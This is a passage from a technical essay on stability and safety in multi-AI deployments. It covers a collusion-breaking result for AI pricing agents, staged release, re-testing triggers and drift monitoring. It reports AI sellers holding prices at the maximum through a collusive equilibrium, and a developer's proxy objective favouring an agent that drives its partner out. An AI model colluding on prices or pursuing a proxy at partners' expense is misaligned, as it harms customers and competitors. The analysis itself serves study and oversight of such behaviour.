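Limiting the step size prevents overshooting if the equilibrium is unique, but with several equilibria it only delays the failure. On the server with b = 1.5, agents that start at (0.41, 0.39) and play best responses drive agent 2's use to zero in 10 rounds. With gradient steps of size 0.1, they do so in 76 rounds.

Changing who takes part can have a larger effect. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study N sellers who offer identical goods and have no costs. In each round, every seller sets a price between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price makes the sale. The AI sellers play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can keep the price at 1. Then a human replaces one of them and follows a no-regret strategy. If the replaced seller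 had been earning no more than the median profit, the average price falls to roughly (1 + ln N)/N.

The argument is short if the human replaces the seller with the lowest profit:

1. All profits together are at most 1 a round, so this seller was earning at most c = 1/N.
2. The AI sellers were in equilibrium, so switching to a no-regret strategy cannot earn this seller more than c.
3. By always charging p, the human would have earned p in every round in which all the AI sellers charged more than p. Having no regret means that such rounds make up at most a share c/p of the total.
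4. Adding up these shares over all prices from 0 to 1 gives the average of the lowest AI price. It is at most c + c·ln(1/c), which equals (1 + ln N)/N.

This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.056 with a hundred. If a seller's profit is at or below the median, c is below 2/N, so the limit at most doubles. The result fails for the most profitable seller. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price stays near 1 after a human replaces that seller, because the other sellers deter only each other.

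The theorem for a single human shares a weakness with frozen-partner tests, since it also holds the AI sellers' strategies fixed. Collina and colleagues prove that if the AI sellers can form a new equilibrium once they know about the human, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. Several humans are more dependable, because with M no-regret sellers the average price is at most about M/e^(M − 1), whatever the others do. That bound is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. A regulator who expects the AI sellers to adapt should therefore want several independent no-regret sellers rather than one.

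In the model, the cheapest seller takes the whole market, so its numbers will not apply to hotels that differ in location and quality. Real people may also have regret. However, Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents, which is consistent with the model's results.

### Releasing in stages and re-testing

A staged release keeps the group close to equilibrium, provided the group has time to recover between stages. Suppose each stage moves the group a distance d from equilibrium, and a fraction q of any distance remains after each round. With a stage every m rounds, the distance can build up to d/(1 − q^m). If q is 0.9, the distance can reach 10·d with a stage every round, but only about 1.5·d with a stage every ten rounds.

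Staging a release cannot make it safe if the new agents never adapt. When hare hunters that don't learn replace 30% of a stag-hunting population, the rest switch to hare, however slowly the replacement happens. But staging lets someone stop at 20%, when hunting stag still yields 3.2 and hunting hare yields 3, provided the monitor records the difference between the two payoffs.

| Trigger for a new test | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
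|---|---|---|
| A new partner joins | A group that settles with six members may oscillate with seven | Recovery from a push, with the newcomer present |
| An owner retrains or replaces a partner | The partner may start elsewhere or adapt differently | Re-matched groups, and best responses to the new partner |
| Recovery takes longer than before | The equilibrium may be close to losing its stability | Larger pushes, until the group fails to return |
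| Behaviour leaves the tested range | No earlier test or certificate applies | New starting points around the current behaviour |

The monitor also needs to track the partners' results and the true objective. An alarm triggered by a fall in agent 1's payoff would have missed the drift on the server, because that payoff was rising.

Xie and colleagues advise investigating if one training update changes a model by more than 0.05 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, or if its total change since the start exceeds 0.3. Stable runs stayed below 0.02 per update and 0.15 in total. Xie and colleagues calibrated these limits on two tasks, so thresholds for another system should come from that system's own record.

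An alarm that triggers after the group has crossed into another basin of attraction may come too late. In a stag hunt, withdrawing the new agents won't get a population that has switched to hunting hare to hunt stag again. The alarm has to trigger far enough from the basin boundary for someone to act before the group crosses it.

### When the developer controls only one agent

The main objection to much of this is that a developer seldom controls its partners' payoffs or updates. A hotel cannot charge a competing hotel for cutting its prices or tell its owner how often to retrain. A platform operator, a regulator or a company that owns the whole team can realistically set payments and temperatures and decide who may take part.

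A developer who changes the game on their own may get a worse result. Suppose only agent 1 faces the added cost τ·x1²/2 on the server with b = 1.5. The equilibrium becomes unique again once τ exceeds 0.5, but at that equilibrium, (0, 1), agent 1 gives up the whole service.

Narrower claims and worst-outcome reports still work despite the objection, because they change what the evaluator reports and not what the partners do. They still depend on a reasonable guess about how partners adapt. Staged release and monitoring also work, as long as the developer can pause the release and see enough of the partners' behaviour.

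Limiting updates can still partly work, because developers control their own agent. If agent 1 stays fixed at 0.4 after release, agent 2's best response is 1 − 1.5·0.4 = 0.4, and the equilibrium that was unstable when both agents adapted is now stable. This works less well with more partners. If one of the four server agents with b = 0.5 is fixed at 0.4 and the other three play simultaneous best responses, their oscillations stop growing but never die out.

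The developer's incentives are also a problem. An agent fixed at 0.4 earns 0.08, while one fixed at 1 drives its partner out and earns 0.5, so a developer who selects on the proxy objective would choose the agent fixed at 1.
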